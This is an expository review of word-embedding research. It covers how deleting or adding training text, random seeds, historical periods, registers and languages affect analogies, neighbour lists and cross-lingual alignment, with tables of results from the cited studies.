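An embedding might place Lisbon relative to Portugal as it places Cairo relative to Egypt because it was trained on sentences that mention a country and its capital together. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* by deleting those sentences. They trained on about 106 million sentences, four-fifths of those in a web corpus of 3 billion tokens. For each relation, they removed every sentence that contained both words of any of the relation's pairs, then trained a new CBOW embedding on the rest.

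Deletion also leaves each word with less text. A second version therefore replaced each deleted sentence with two from the reserve, one containing Lisbon and the other Portugal. A harsher edit removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list, so Lisbon never appeared with Cairo either. The table gives the percentage of analogy questions answered correctly.

| Relation | Full text | Pairs deleted | Pairs replaced | Any two words deleted | Any two words replaced |
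|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital, worldwide | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| US city and state | 14.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Family words | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Country and nationality | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 83.1 |
| Average, 2013 question set | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Person and occupation | 45.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
| Average, newer and broader set | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.0 |

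Chiang and colleagues call the loss marginal, which is fair for the broader set but less so for capitals. The number of correct answers for capitals fell by more than a third after an edit that removed fewer than one sentence in a thousand. Replacing those sentences with others recovered almost none of the loss, so the missing information must have been in the sentences that paired a country with its capital.

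The embedding lost quite specific information, though. Given Australia, Canberra and Spain, the edited embedding ranked Barcelona and Valencia highest and Madrid fifth, so it still favored large Spanish cities but no longer singled out the capital. The right capital was among the 50 nearest words 79.2% of the time, down from 91.2% before the edit. On Wikipedia, deleting the pairs lowered the average on the 2013 set from 59.0% to 52.0%.

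The harsher edit lowered some scores and raised others. The score on questions such as "Plato is to philosopher as Dante is to …" fell from 45.1% to 12.0%. Adding replacement sentences raised it to 34.9%, so about two-thirds of the loss came from having too little text about each person. The score on pairs of opposites such as *before* and *after* rose from 29.4% to 44.6% when every Wikipedia sentence with two words from the list of opposites was removed, 21 million sentences in all.

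Chiang and colleagues conclude that the embedding learns about each word separately. *Madrid* still appears near words for government buildings, culture and Europe after every mention of Spain alongside it is deleted. Most of the analogies still work after the deletion, even though the two words of a pair never occur together. This fits the attribute model better than a literal reading of Ethayarajh and colleagues' condition for analogies, which includes how often the two words occur together.

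The scoring excluded the question words as answers, so *queen* could still be chosen just for being close to *king*. The scores that held up after the deletion are therefore weak evidence that the differences stayed parallel. Chiang and colleagues also plotted countries and capitals in two dimensions before and after the deletion. The lines between them kept roughly the same direction, but a two-dimensional plot of 300-dimensional vectors is a loose check.

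Korchinski and colleagues took a Wikipedia co-occurrence table of 10,000 words and set the cells for every pair in a relation to zero. Analogy accuracy hardly fell, as their model predicts for an edit that changes only one cell per row. In a synthetic table with eight attributes, accuracy was still perfect at eight dimensions, whether they removed the pairs for the strongest or the weakest attribute. In both tables, accuracy suffered at higher dimensions, because the edit adds small, noisy eigenvectors that larger embeddings include.

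Zeroing a cell removes less information than deleting a sentence. A sentence that names Madrid and Spain often contains *capital* too, so deleting the sentence also weakens the link between *Madrid* and *capital*. This may be why results for capitals dropped so much more in Chiang and colleagues' experiment.

### Adding nonsense and taking text away

Dev and colleagues made the opposite edit, appending up to 2.5 billion random tokens to a billion tokens of Wikipedia. They drew the random tokens with equal probability from the 10,000 most frequent words. They then trained GloVe with and without the added tokens and rotated one embedding onto the other. The RMSE rose from about 0.7 with the fewest random tokens to about 1.6 with the most. By their calibration, these errors are similar to those from adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.04 and 0.09 to every coordinate. Changing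 the method or the text was equivalent to much more noise, with a standard deviation of 0.21 or more.

Random text of this kind favours no pair of words over another, so it dilutes the existing patterns without adding competing ones. The space as a whole stayed largely intact, but the small overall error could hide large shifts in the 10,000 common words that make up the nonsense. With five neighbours on each side, 2.5 billion random tokens add about 250 co-occurrences to every pair of these words, which is a large change for pairs that rarely occur together in real text. The other 90,000 words in the comparison never occur in the nonsense, so their counts stay the same. If the whole error fell on the 10,000 affected words, their RMSE would be 1.6 × √10, or about 5.1, roughly the error between Wikipedia and the smaller web crawl.

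Dev and colleagues also repeatedly appended a single sequence of 100 to 10,000 medium-frequency words. This raised the error only slightly more, which they attribute to the small share of the vocabulary that the sequence affects.

Real text moves the vectors much further than nonsense does. Dev and colleagues trained GloVe on longer and longer stretches of Wikipedia and aligned each embedding with the one trained on all 4.57 billion tokens.

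| Tokens in the sample | RMSE, 10,000 most frequent words | RMSE, 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 3.07 | 3.90 |
| 1 billion | 4.05 | 4.18 |
| 100 million | 4.20 | 4.37 |
| 1 million | 5.08 | 4.64 |

Even the 2.5-billion-token sample, more than half of the full corpus, leaves an error of 3.90 over the 100,000 words, slightly more than the error between word2vec and GloVe on the same text.

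The errors in the last column vary suspiciously little. A million tokens contain many of the 100,000 words rarely or never, so an embedding trained on them can't be nearly as good as one trained on 100 million, yet the errors are 4.64 and 4.37. This is probably because GloVe starts with very short vectors, and the vector of a word with little text barely changes during training. The error for such a word is then about the length of the target vector, even if the small embedding has learned almost nothing about it. RMSE is therefore a poor measure of how much a small corpus has in common with a large one.

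These errors also vary by chance. Dev and colleagues drew five samples of each size. For samples of a billion tokens, the standard deviation of the RMSE was about 0.14 when they aligned each sample with the full corpus and 0.35 when they aligned the samples with each other. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two RMSEs may therefore be due to chance.

### How much chance alone changes an embedding

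Rettenmeier treats each training run as a draw from a probability distribution that the method and corpus determine, and defines instability as the average distance between two draws. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) credits Hellrich and Hahn with first pointing out how much a word's nearest neighbours change between random seeds.

In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea trained word2vec three times on the arts pages of the *New York Times* (about 690,000 tokens) and listed the ten nearest neighbours of *international* each time. Only *metropolitan* and *national* were on all three lists. One list also included *philadelphia* and *folk*, and another included *jazz* and *glimmerglass* (an opera festival). On average, two runs shared four of the ten neighbours.

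Seeing a word more often stabilizes its embedding less than one might expect. In a standard newspaper corpus, words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable, and words of middling frequency ranged from very stable to very unstable. Frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variation in stability in a regression on words that occur in all seven corpora. That restriction leaves out most rare words, so the figure probably understates the importance of frequency.

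Stability also depended on the method. When both embeddings came from the same kind of text, GloVe was the most stable, closely followed by the reduced PMI table, with word2vec well behind. Only word2vec, which doesn't start by counting co-occurrences, is sensitive to the order of the text. Where a word first appeared in the text had the largest weight in the regression, but dropping it reduced the explained variation only from 30.1% to 29.1%.

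Embeddings vary with the random seed and also with the corpus, which is itself a sample. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno separated these two sources of chance by training repeatedly on documents in a fixed order, on documents in shuffled order, and on bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample contains as many documents as the original, picked at random with replacement, so it repeats some and leaves out about 37%. They tested four methods on six modest corpora, including court opinions, newspaper sections and Reddit forums.

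A word's ten nearest neighbours in one bootstrap sample sometimes had no overlap with its ten nearest neighbours in another. The neighbours varied more when the corpus was smaller or the documents were longer. A defendant's name may occur fifty times in one court opinion and nowhere else, so it appears in a sample only if that opinion does. Antoniak and Mimno conclude that embeddings "only measure properties of a curated corpus" and recommend averaging similarities over many bootstrap samples.

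Retraining dozens of times is computationally intensive. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) estimates the uncertainty in GloVe vectors with less computation. If the neighbour vectors and per-word corrections stay fixed, each word's vector is the solution of a weighted regression on its row of log counts, so ordinary regression theory gives its margin of error. The estimate leaves out variation in the neighbour vectors.

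A difference between embeddings trained on two texts can be attributed to the texts only if it is larger than the differences between runs on the same text. For a claim about a language, the relevant comparison is with runs on bootstrap samples of the text, since the question is what another sample of the same language would give. Even bootstrapping understates that variation, because resampling Wikipedia only returns Wikipedia articles, never novels or conversations.

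### Text from other periods

Old books give historical linguists a natural experiment in replacing the training text, because they contain the same words with older meanings. The usual procedure, which Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky used in 2016, is to train one embedding per decade and rotate each onto the next. A word's change of meaning is measured by the cosine distance between its two aligned vectors (1 minus their cosine similarity). Using this measure, Hamilton and colleagues proposed that frequent words change more slowly (the law of conformity) and that words with many senses change faster (the law of innovation).

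Researchers also read the total mismatch after rotation as a measure of how far apart two corpora are. Yin, Sachidananda and Prabhakar (2018), in *The Global Anchor Method for Quantifying Linguistic Shifts and Domain Adaptation*, show that this is almost the same as comparing the two tables of dot products. If word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, both measures depend only on the angles between the spaces that the two embeddings' columns span. For a single angle θ, they are

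mismatch after rotation = 2 sin(θ/2)

difference between dot-product tables = √2 sin θ

Dividing the first by the second gives 1/(√2 cos(θ/2)), which rises from 0.707 for identical spaces to 1 for spaces at right angles. Yin and colleagues trained an embedding for each year of Google Books from 1900 to 2000 and compared every pair of years. The ratio averaged 0.826 and ranged from 0.774 to 0.855.

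Those ratios also roughly show how large the mismatches were. If all the angles between two years were equal, a ratio of 0.826 would mean an angle of about 62 degrees, and even the most similar pair of years would be about 48 degrees apart. Unrelated embeddings would be close to 90 degrees apart. English surely didn't change that much between neighbouring years, so much of the mismatch must come from chance or from which books each year's sample contained.

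In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) built control corpora to measure that part. They used English fiction from Google Books, with 10 million five-word sequences for each year from 1900 to 1999, grouped by decade. For the first control, they shuffled the sequences among the decades, so every "decade" contained text from the whole century and no word could change its meaning from one to the next. For the second, they drew 30 samples from 1999 alone.

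Words still appeared to change in the shuffled corpus, though less than in the real one. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change, which is the pattern behind the law of conformity, was nearly the same in both, at −0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one. In a regression, frequency explained 67% of the variation in the real corpus and 56% in the shuffled one.

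Dubossarsky (2018), a thesis that reprints the paper, explains how this happens. Two random samples of text give a rare word rather different vectors even if its meaning is the same. Within the 1999 samples, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.295 in the PMI table and −0.793 after singular value decomposition reduced that table to 300 dimensions. The reduction strengthened the correlation because it distorts the rows of rare words more than those of common ones. The word2vec results were similar.

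The law of innovation was no better supported. Adding the number of senses to frequency raised the explained variation only from 67% to 68% in the real corpus, and the number of senses had nearly the same weight in the shuffled one. Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that the laws have only residual effects. One such effect appeared in the uncompressed PMI table, where frequency explained 8% of the variation in the real corpus and none in the shuffled one.

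Average change was larger in the real decades than in the shuffled ones, so the method does detect real changes in meaning. Without a control, though, it can't tell which words changed, because a rare word with a stable meaning can look much like a common word whose meaning has shifted.

Very small historical corpora make this harder still. Jayatilleke and de Silva (2026), in *Dynamics of Meaning*, studied Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, from the 13th to the 20th century. Their dated texts total 64,813 words from 59 books, less than a tenth of the newspaper text on which two runs shared four out of ten neighbours. They trained a separate skip-gram embedding for each of six centuries and rotated the others onto the 13th-century one, using the 210 words that occur in all six. They judged this rotation more stable for tracking neighbours than comparing similarity tables.

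The second set of embeddings started from a fastText model already trained on modern Sinhala web text, and the average mismatch after rotation was much lower, 57.6 against 174.2. This drop may not reflect the language itself, because all six embeddings began from the same vectors and would have stayed fairly close to each other whatever the old books contained.

Jayatilleke and de Silva then used the Llama-3.1 language model, which they had trained further on the Sinhala corpus, leaving out one sentence at a time to see how much each contributed to a word's apparent change. A few sentences accounted for a significant part of that change. This resembles what Antoniak and Mimno found with whole documents, and it makes a shuffled control especially important, since moving a few influential sentences between centuries would also alter the apparent change. Jayatilleke and de Silva also cite a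 2023 test of change-detection methods on texts of about 150,000 tokens, in which performance dropped by an average of 67%.

### Text in other registers

A register is the style of language used in a particular situation, such as a tweet or an encyclopedia article. In *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures* (2022), Dunn, Li and Sastre compared tweets, Wikipedia and web pages in 17 languages other than English, with up to 100 million words of each. For the 1,000 most common words in each language, they counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours two embeddings shared.

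In Finnish, embeddings from tweets and from Wikipedia shared 14.3% of their neighbours. Wikipedia and web pages shared 19.6%, and web pages and tweets 24.8%. The overlap between registers was this low even though the words were common and the corpora large by the standards of Antoniak and Mimno's study.

Dunn and his co-authors could predict these numbers before any training. They ranked the most frequent words or short character sequences in each language by their frequency in two corpora, then correlated the ranks. For the three Finnish pairs the correlations were 0.59, 0.66 and 0.72, in the same order as the overlaps. Across all 17 languages, the correlation between corpus similarity and embedding similarity averaged 0.861 with 10 million words per corpus and 0.937 with 100 million.

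Each of those correlations is calculated from only three pairs of registers, and two unrelated sets of three numbers have a correlation above 0.72 about a quarter of the time. But at 100 million words all 17 languages were above 0.72, which is very unlikely to be luck. The 17 results aren't fully independent, because tweets and Wikipedia are probably the most distant pair in most languages. Still, the study is good evidence that the text determines a word's neighbours in a regular way.

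In Arabic, all three pairs of embeddings became more alike as the corpora grew, but the tweet and Wikipedia embeddings remained much further apart than the other two pairs. More text removes chance differences, so the differences that remain at 100 million words are more likely to come from the registers.

### Broad directions and local neighbourhoods

Embeddings seem robust in the deletion and noise experiments but fragile in the seed and register experiments. Most of this conflict disappears once we separate the broad directions of the space from each word's nearest neighbors.

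A neighbour list depends on small differences between cosines. In the earlier example with noise at σ = 0.25, the cosine between a word and a close neighbour shifted at random by about 0.03. If twenty words have cosines within 0.03 of the tenth-nearest word's, chance largely determines which of them make the top ten. A direction such as singular to plural is instead an average over many word pairs. Averaging 50 pairs shrinks independent errors by a factor of √50, or about 7, so the direction can be stable even when each pair's difference is unreliable.

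Chiang and colleagues' results for capitals show the same contrast. Deleting the pairs cut the share of exact answers by 37%, but cut the share of answers within the nearest 50 words by only 13%.

The evidence for stable directions comes mainly from edits that leave most of a corpus in place. Deleting the sentences that pair countries with capitals leaves 99.9% of the text, so a direction that exists only because the corpus is an encyclopedia would also survive. Replacing the text is a harder test, but the studies of periods and registers applied it to neighbour lists and the movement of single words, which differ most between corpora. For directions, the best evidence from replacing the text within English is Dev and colleagues' transfer of analogies from Wikipedia vectors to web-crawl vectors.

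## Rotating one language's embeddings onto another's

An English corpus and a Spanish one differ more than any two English corpora do, because almost all the word forms differ too. The two embeddings share hardly any words, so the word pairs used to fit a map between them have to come from a seed dictionary, a list of words with their translations. If the map also places words outside the dictionary next to their translations, the two spaces share structure that the dictionary did not supply.

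### The first maps between languages

The idea began with a plot in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013). Mikolov, Le and Sutskever reduced the English vectors for the numbers one to five to two dimensions, did the same for the Spanish *uno* to *cinco*, and rotated the plots by hand until they looked alike. They did this for a few animals too. They explained the similarity by saying that speakers of all languages share the same world, in which, for example, a cat is smaller than a dog.

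A few words in a hand-turned picture are weak evidence, so they also ran a proper test. They trained English, Spanish and Czech vectors on text from a 2011 machine-translation workshop (575, 84 and 155 million tokens) and used Google Translate to translate the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language. Then they looked for the matrix *W* that makes

Σ ‖*Wx*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ‖²

as small as possible, where *x*ᵢ is the vector of a source word and *z*ᵢ the vector of its translation. To translate each of the next 1,000 words, they multiplied its vector by *W* and took the target word with the highest cosine similarity. The table gives the percentage that agreed with Google Translate. It also includes two simpler methods, one that picks the most similar spelling and one that compares raw co-occurrence counts.

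| Direction | Spelling | Counts | Linear map | Linear map, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 13 | 19 | 33 | 51 |
| Spanish to English | 18 | 20 | 35 | 52 |
| English to Czech | 5 | 9 | 27 | 47 |
| Czech to English | 7 | 11 | 23 | 42 |

Spelling is a much poorer guide for translating between English and Czech than between English and Spanish, but the map does only somewhat worse on Czech, so it isn't just finding words that look alike. The scores also understate the map's accuracy, because synonyms counted as mistakes. In a later run, the map's three best guesses for *imperio* (empire) were *dictatorship*, *imperialism* and *tyranny*. Google Translate was sometimes wrong too. It translated the English *must* into Czech as *mošt* (cider), while the map chose the right verb.

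With several billion words of Google News, English-to-Spanish scores rose to 53% for the top word and 75% for the top five. English-to-Vietnamese scores were only 10% and 30%, which Mikolov and colleagues attributed partly to the many synonyms in their Vietnamese vocabulary.

They had removed every word containing a capital letter, so names could not help the map. However, their best maps were far from rotations. The best English-to-Spanish map used 800-dimensional English vectors and 200-dimensional Spanish ones. A matrix from 800 dimensions to 200 sends at least 600 dimensions of the English space to zero, so it cannot preserve distances. The experiment therefore shows that a linear map can predict the positions of Spanish words from those of English words, which is weaker than showing that the two spaces have the same shape.

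### From any linear map to a rotation

A rotation tests the stronger claim. Xing and colleagues set every word vector to length 1, so that dot products equal the cosines researchers use to compare words. They then needed a map that preserved those lengths, which a rotation does and most matrices don't. Smith and colleagues reached the same restriction through their round-trip argument.

Both groups got better translations with the restriction, so the stretching the unrestricted matrix learned probably reflected noise in the dictionary pairs more than a real difference between the languages. More freedom hadn't helped in 2013 either, when a neural network, which can bend a space as well as stretch it, did no better than the linear map.

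### New words in Spanish and French

Dev and colleagues trained embeddings on the English, Spanish and French Wikipedias and fitted a plain rotation using the most frequent English words that had a translation. They then tested it on the next 1,000 English words and their translations, which had not been used for fitting. The table gives the percentage of words whose translation was the nearest neighbour, or among the nearest five or ten.

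| Words | Nearest | Nearest five | Nearest ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, 5,000 fitted pairs | 49.2 | 78.3 | 81.6 |
| Spanish, 1,000 new pairs | 31.7 | 70.4 | 76.2 |
| French, 10,000 fitted pairs | 51.2 | 79.3 | 84.8 |
| French, 1,000 new pairs | 34.3 | 57.6 | 70.1 |

Before the rotation, none of the new words had its translation among its ten nearest neighbours. Ten words picked at random from the 12,000 in the Spanish test would include the translation less than 0.1% of the time.

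The scores for the single nearest word are low because Dev and colleagues searched both languages at once, so synonyms and related words in a word's own language competed with its translation. After the rotation, the five nearest neighbours of *woman* were *her*, *girl*, *mujer*, *mother* and *man*. *Mujer* is the nearest Spanish word, but it counts as a miss in the first column. That is probably why the Spanish score more than doubles between the first column and the second, and why the score for ten neighbours is the better guide to the fit.

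By contrast, the small pool of candidates raises the scores. It held 12,000 words for Spanish and 22,000 for French, against 200,000 in the standard test, so these scores can't be compared with those from other studies. The Spanish and French scores can't be compared with each other either, and the lower French scores for five and ten neighbours may only reflect the larger pool.

New words did worse than fitted ones, by 17 points in both languages for the nearest word but by only 5 points in Spanish for ten neighbours. Some of the gap is probably overfitting, but the new words are also rarer and have noisier vectors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

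### Aligning languages without a dictionary

Alignments made without a seed dictionary are better evidence of a shared shape. Conneau and colleagues compared a rotation fitted on 5,000 known translation pairs with one they found by adversarial training and then refined. Each figure is the percentage of English test words whose top-ranked translation was correct.

| From English to | With a dictionary | Without a dictionary |
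|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| German | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 32.5 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 28.2 |

The dictionary did not improve results for the three western European languages. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the refinement step can even do better than the dictionary because it isn't limited to 5,000 word pairs.

Artetxe and colleagues explain that if two spaces had exactly the same shape, their tables of word-to-word similarities would be identical apart from the order of the rows and columns, and the reordering that matched them would be the dictionary. Finding thousands of translations this way means that a word's similarities to the rest of its own vocabulary are enough to identify its translation in another language.

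The shapes only have to match roughly, however. In Artetxe and colleagues' English–Italian test, true translations had an average cosine of 0.582 under the best map, which is an angle of about 54 degrees. Unrelated vectors of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, while two at that angle are 0.91 apart. Retrieval can still work because, in 300 dimensions, few other words come even that close.

The spread of the word vectors in each direction may be enough to point the rotation in roughly the right direction and start the search, though it doesn't identify individual words. Conneau and colleagues tried a map that gave the two clouds of vectors the same average and the same spread in each direction, and this failed. Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, also began by matching the spread, but then improved the match in repeated rounds, and their results were competitive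 with those of maps fitted on a dictionary.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured the distance between two languages by matching the 2,000 most frequent words of each and calculating how much the two sets of similarities still differed. The Romance languages came out close together and Chinese furthest from everything else, as one would expect if the shape came from the language. But English was as far from German, its relative, as from French, and Russian was closest to Spanish. They point out that Russian and Spanish share some grammar, such as leaving out subject pronouns, and concede that something else, such as corpus size, might explain English's isolation.

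### Linear maps and preserved analogies

Translation retrieval concerns single words rather than the differences between them that make up linear structure. Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, connect the two with a theorem about affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and then add a fixed shift, *M*(*x*) = *Ax* + *b*. They prove that a map between two spaces is affine if and only if it preserves analogies, meaning that whenever woman − man equals queen − king in one space, the corresponding differences are equal in the other.

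One direction is easy. The shift *b* cancels out of every difference, and a matrix turns equal differences into equal differences.

For the other direction, we centre both spaces so that the map sends the origin to itself. For any two points, (*x* + *y*) − *y* = *x* − 0. A map that preserves equal differences therefore satisfies *M*(*x* + *y*) − *M*(*y*) = *M*(*x*), so it preserves sums. Adding *x* repeatedly gives *M*(3*x*) = 3*M*(*x*), and the same holds for any whole number. Replacing *x* with *x*/3 gives *M*(*x*/3) = *M*(*x*)/3, and the same reasoning covers all fractions. If the map has no sudden jumps, it preserves all multiples, and a map that preserves sums and multiples is linear.

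The proof requires the map to be defined everywhere, including at points with no word, such as half the vector for *king*. Real vocabularies are finite, and four word vectors almost never form an exact parallelogram, so a map could preserve every exact analogy in the vocabulary and still be far from linear. For real embeddings, the theorem suggests that preserving analogies and being linear should go together approximately.

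The theorem also concerns affine maps, not rotations. Two languages could share all their parallel differences and still align badly under a rotation, as can two skip-gram solutions for the same corpus. If a rotation fits well, the two languages' embeddings share distances as well as parallel differences.

Peng and colleagues tested the connection on twelve languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Finnish and Latvian. For five relations (capitals, nationalities, male and female words, animals and their kinds, plurals), they collected at least 30 word pairs that exist in every language of a group. Using three sets of pretrained vectors, they measured the error of the best linear map they could find for each language pair and relation, where 1 means the map predicts nothing. They compared this error with the geometric mean of the two languages' accuracies on analogy questions. Lower error went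 with higher accuracy across 18 combinations of relation and vector set, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.96.

In practice, neither number measures quite what the theorem is about. Each fit used about 60 words, few enough for an unrestricted matrix in 100 or 300 dimensions to fit them all exactly, so the best linear map should leave no error. The errors that Peng and colleagues list, roughly 0.15 to 0.85, must depend on where their gradient descent stopped. Gradient descent fits the strongest patterns in the source vectors first, so a small remaining error probably means that the words vary in similar ways in both languages, but it doesn't measure how linear the true map is.

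The analogy number has a different weakness, because it measures how well each embedding solves its own questions and doesn't compare the two languages. In one set of word2vec vectors, the Spanish embedding solved between 7% and 17% of the questions for the four relations tested. For each relation, the five language pairs with Spanish all fitted worse than any of the ten without it. In a set of fastText vectors, Spanish solved between 40% and 87% and fitted about as well as the other languages. The language and the word pairs were the same, so the difference must come from the corpus or the training. A poor embedding solves few analogies and aligns badly with every other embedding, and that alone would produce much of the correlation.

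### Matching axes in seven languages

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, looked for directions that each have their own meaning and tested whether different languages share them. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which treats the coordinates of an embedding as mixtures of unknown independent quantities and tries to separate them. ICA first centres and stretches the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Any rotation preserves this, so ICA is free to choose one. Mixtures of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve, so it chooses the rotation that makes the words' coordinates along each axis least like a bell curve.

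In English, the resulting axes were often easy to name. *Ferrari* scored high on the axes for cars and Italian things, and *kurosawa* on those for film and Japanese things. This resembles Korchinski and colleagues' model of words as lists of attributes.

Yamagiwa and colleagues ran independent component analysis (ICA) separately on the embeddings of 50,000 words each from English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They then paired the axes whose values correlated most strongly across translations. The best-matched axes had the same meaning in all seven languages: first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, gave a much less clear match.

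Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA on each language separately, so the procedure could not have adjusted one language's axes to fit another's. They used translations only afterwards, to match axes between languages, and acknowledge that they couldn't have matched them otherwise. They also acknowledge that their figures show only five words per axis.

Matching ICA axes captures far less than a full alignment. When translating from English into five European languages, the matched axes found the right word 19.5% of the time, against 85.0% for a rotation fitted on known pairs. Yamagiwa and colleagues then distorted each space with its own random rotation and stretching. The fitted rotation's score fell to 18.7%, while ICA's barely changed, at 18.6%. Such a distortion changes distances but keeps parallel differences parallel, so ICA finds shared linear structure of the kind in Peng and colleagues'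 theorem, which doesn't depend on shared distances.

Similar axes appeared in image-recognition models, including some never trained to match pictures with text. This supports the idea that some of the structure comes from the world, since cars and plants fall into groups in photographs too. But the world can't explain the grammatical relations, which had the most consistent differences within English.

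### Shared subjects, names and test words

Most of these experiments used Wikipedias, which cover many of the same subjects in every language. Conneau and colleagues measured how much this matters on English and Italian, using the same test dictionary throughout. The rotation fitted on known pairs found 44.9% of the translations with vectors from general web pages and 63.7% with vectors from the two Wikipedias. The Wikipedia vectors also came from a different program, but on the same corpus that program improved the result by only about two percentage points. The rest of the gain came from the text, and Conneau and colleagues suspect the reason is that different Wikipedias have similar co-occurrence statistics.

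Alignment still works without Wikipedia. Artetxe and colleagues used web pages for English, Italian and German and news for Spanish. Their method, which needs no dictionary, succeeded in all ten runs for each language, with an average accuracy of 48.1% from English to Italian, 48.2% to German and 37.3% to Spanish. Conneau and colleagues' method found a usable map in only three of ten runs for Italian, nine for German and six for Spanish.

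Names may explain much of Wikipedia's advantage. Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019), in *Lost in Evaluation*, had speakers of German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi label every word in the standard test dictionaries released by Conneau and colleagues. A quarter of the entries were proper names. Names have no meaning to translate, and their vectors depend on what the corpus contains about their bearers. The German and Danish dictionaries shared 279 names, but alignment with English found 89% of them in German and 51% in Danish. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the size of the Wikipedias, which had 2.3 million articles in German and 0.2 million in Danish.

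They tested this by aligning German with English twice, once with Wikipedia vectors for both languages and once with German vectors from a web corpus and English vectors from a mix of web pages, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus.

| Kind of word | Share of test entries (%) | Correct, Wikipedia (%) | Correct, less similar texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common nouns | 49.6 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| Names | 24.9 | 83.0 | 37.6 |
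| Verbs | 12.5 | 57.9 | 55.5 |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 12.9 | 66.4 | 59.4 |

Weighting by these shares, which are averages over the five languages, gives an overall drop of about 15 points, of which names account for about 11. Ordinary words lost between 2 and 7 points. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that the common shape doesn't come only from parallel encyclopedia articles, though German and English web pages also discuss many of the same things, and the English mixture still included Wikipedia. Mikolov and colleagues' maps had worked on news text with the names removed, which supports the same conclusion.

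The test dictionaries also leave out correct answers. For English to Bulgarian, one alignment method appeared to beat another by 6.7 points. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues checked the 125 words on which only the higher-scoring method was marked correct. For 54% of them, the other method had given a valid form of the right word that the dictionary lacked, such as *шегата* (the joke) instead of *шега* (joke). For another 19%, the dictionary lacked a synonym or sense. They put the corrected gap at 0.1 points, although the counts they give work out to 0.8. The missing answers make retrieval scores too low for languages with many word forms, so comparing them with scores for Spanish or French makes the inflected languages look more different from English than they are.

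Common words dominate the tests as well. Mikolov and colleagues tested on words ranked 5,001 to 6,000 by frequency, and Dev and colleagues on the 1,000 words just after their dictionary ended. When Mikolov and colleagues tested words ranked 15,000 to 19,000, vectors trained on billions of words ranked the right Spanish word in the top five about 60% of the time, down from 75%. Vectors trained on the much smaller workshop corpora did so only 25% of the time. The languages were the same, so most of the gap between 60% and 25% comes from the amount of training text for each word.

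## Whether languages or their texts explain a poor fit

English word embeddings align much better with Spanish ones than with Finnish ones. Spanish grammar is closer to English grammar than Finnish grammar is, but the Spanish Wikipedia is also much larger than the Finnish one, so either the language or the text could explain the difference. Early studies mostly attributed such failures to the languages. Later experiments that kept the language fixed and changed only the text showed that much of the gap came from the text.

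### Dissimilar languages as the explanation

In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić extended the experiments of Conneau and colleagues, who had found rotations without a dictionary for six languages. Of those six, only Esperanto is agglutinative, meaning that it strings separate endings onto a word, as Finnish does in *talossani* (in my house). Søgaard and colleagues added six more languages, four of them agglutinative, and ran the same adversarial search on fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. For comparison, they also fitted a rotation using identically spelled words as the seed dictionary. The table gives the percentage of test words translated correctly and the eigenvector similarity (lower means more similar).

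| From English to | Adversarial search | Identically spelled words | Eigenvector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |

The search did worse where the embedding spaces were less similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Søgaard and colleagues considered complex word forms one of the main obstacles, but the results don't consistently fit that explanation. Hungarian, like Finnish, is agglutinative and has more than ten grammatical cases, yet the search did fairly well on it. It failed on Greek, which has three cases.

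The zeros are failures of the search, like those Hartmann and colleagues found between English embeddings. In about one run in ten, a different random seed brought Estonian, Finnish or Greek up to the level of Turkish, and the identically spelled words gave usable rotations for all three. This weakens Søgaard and colleagues' control for corpus size, in which they retrained the Finnish vectors on 1.7 billion words of web text and the search still found nothing. Because the search failed at both sizes, its results don't show how much the extra text improved the fit.

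Estonian and Finnish, which are close relatives, give mixed evidence that related languages have similarly shaped embeddings. The search aligned them with each other at 29.6% but could align neither with English. With identically spelled words as the dictionary, however, Estonian aligned better with English (31.5%) than with Finnish (24.4%).

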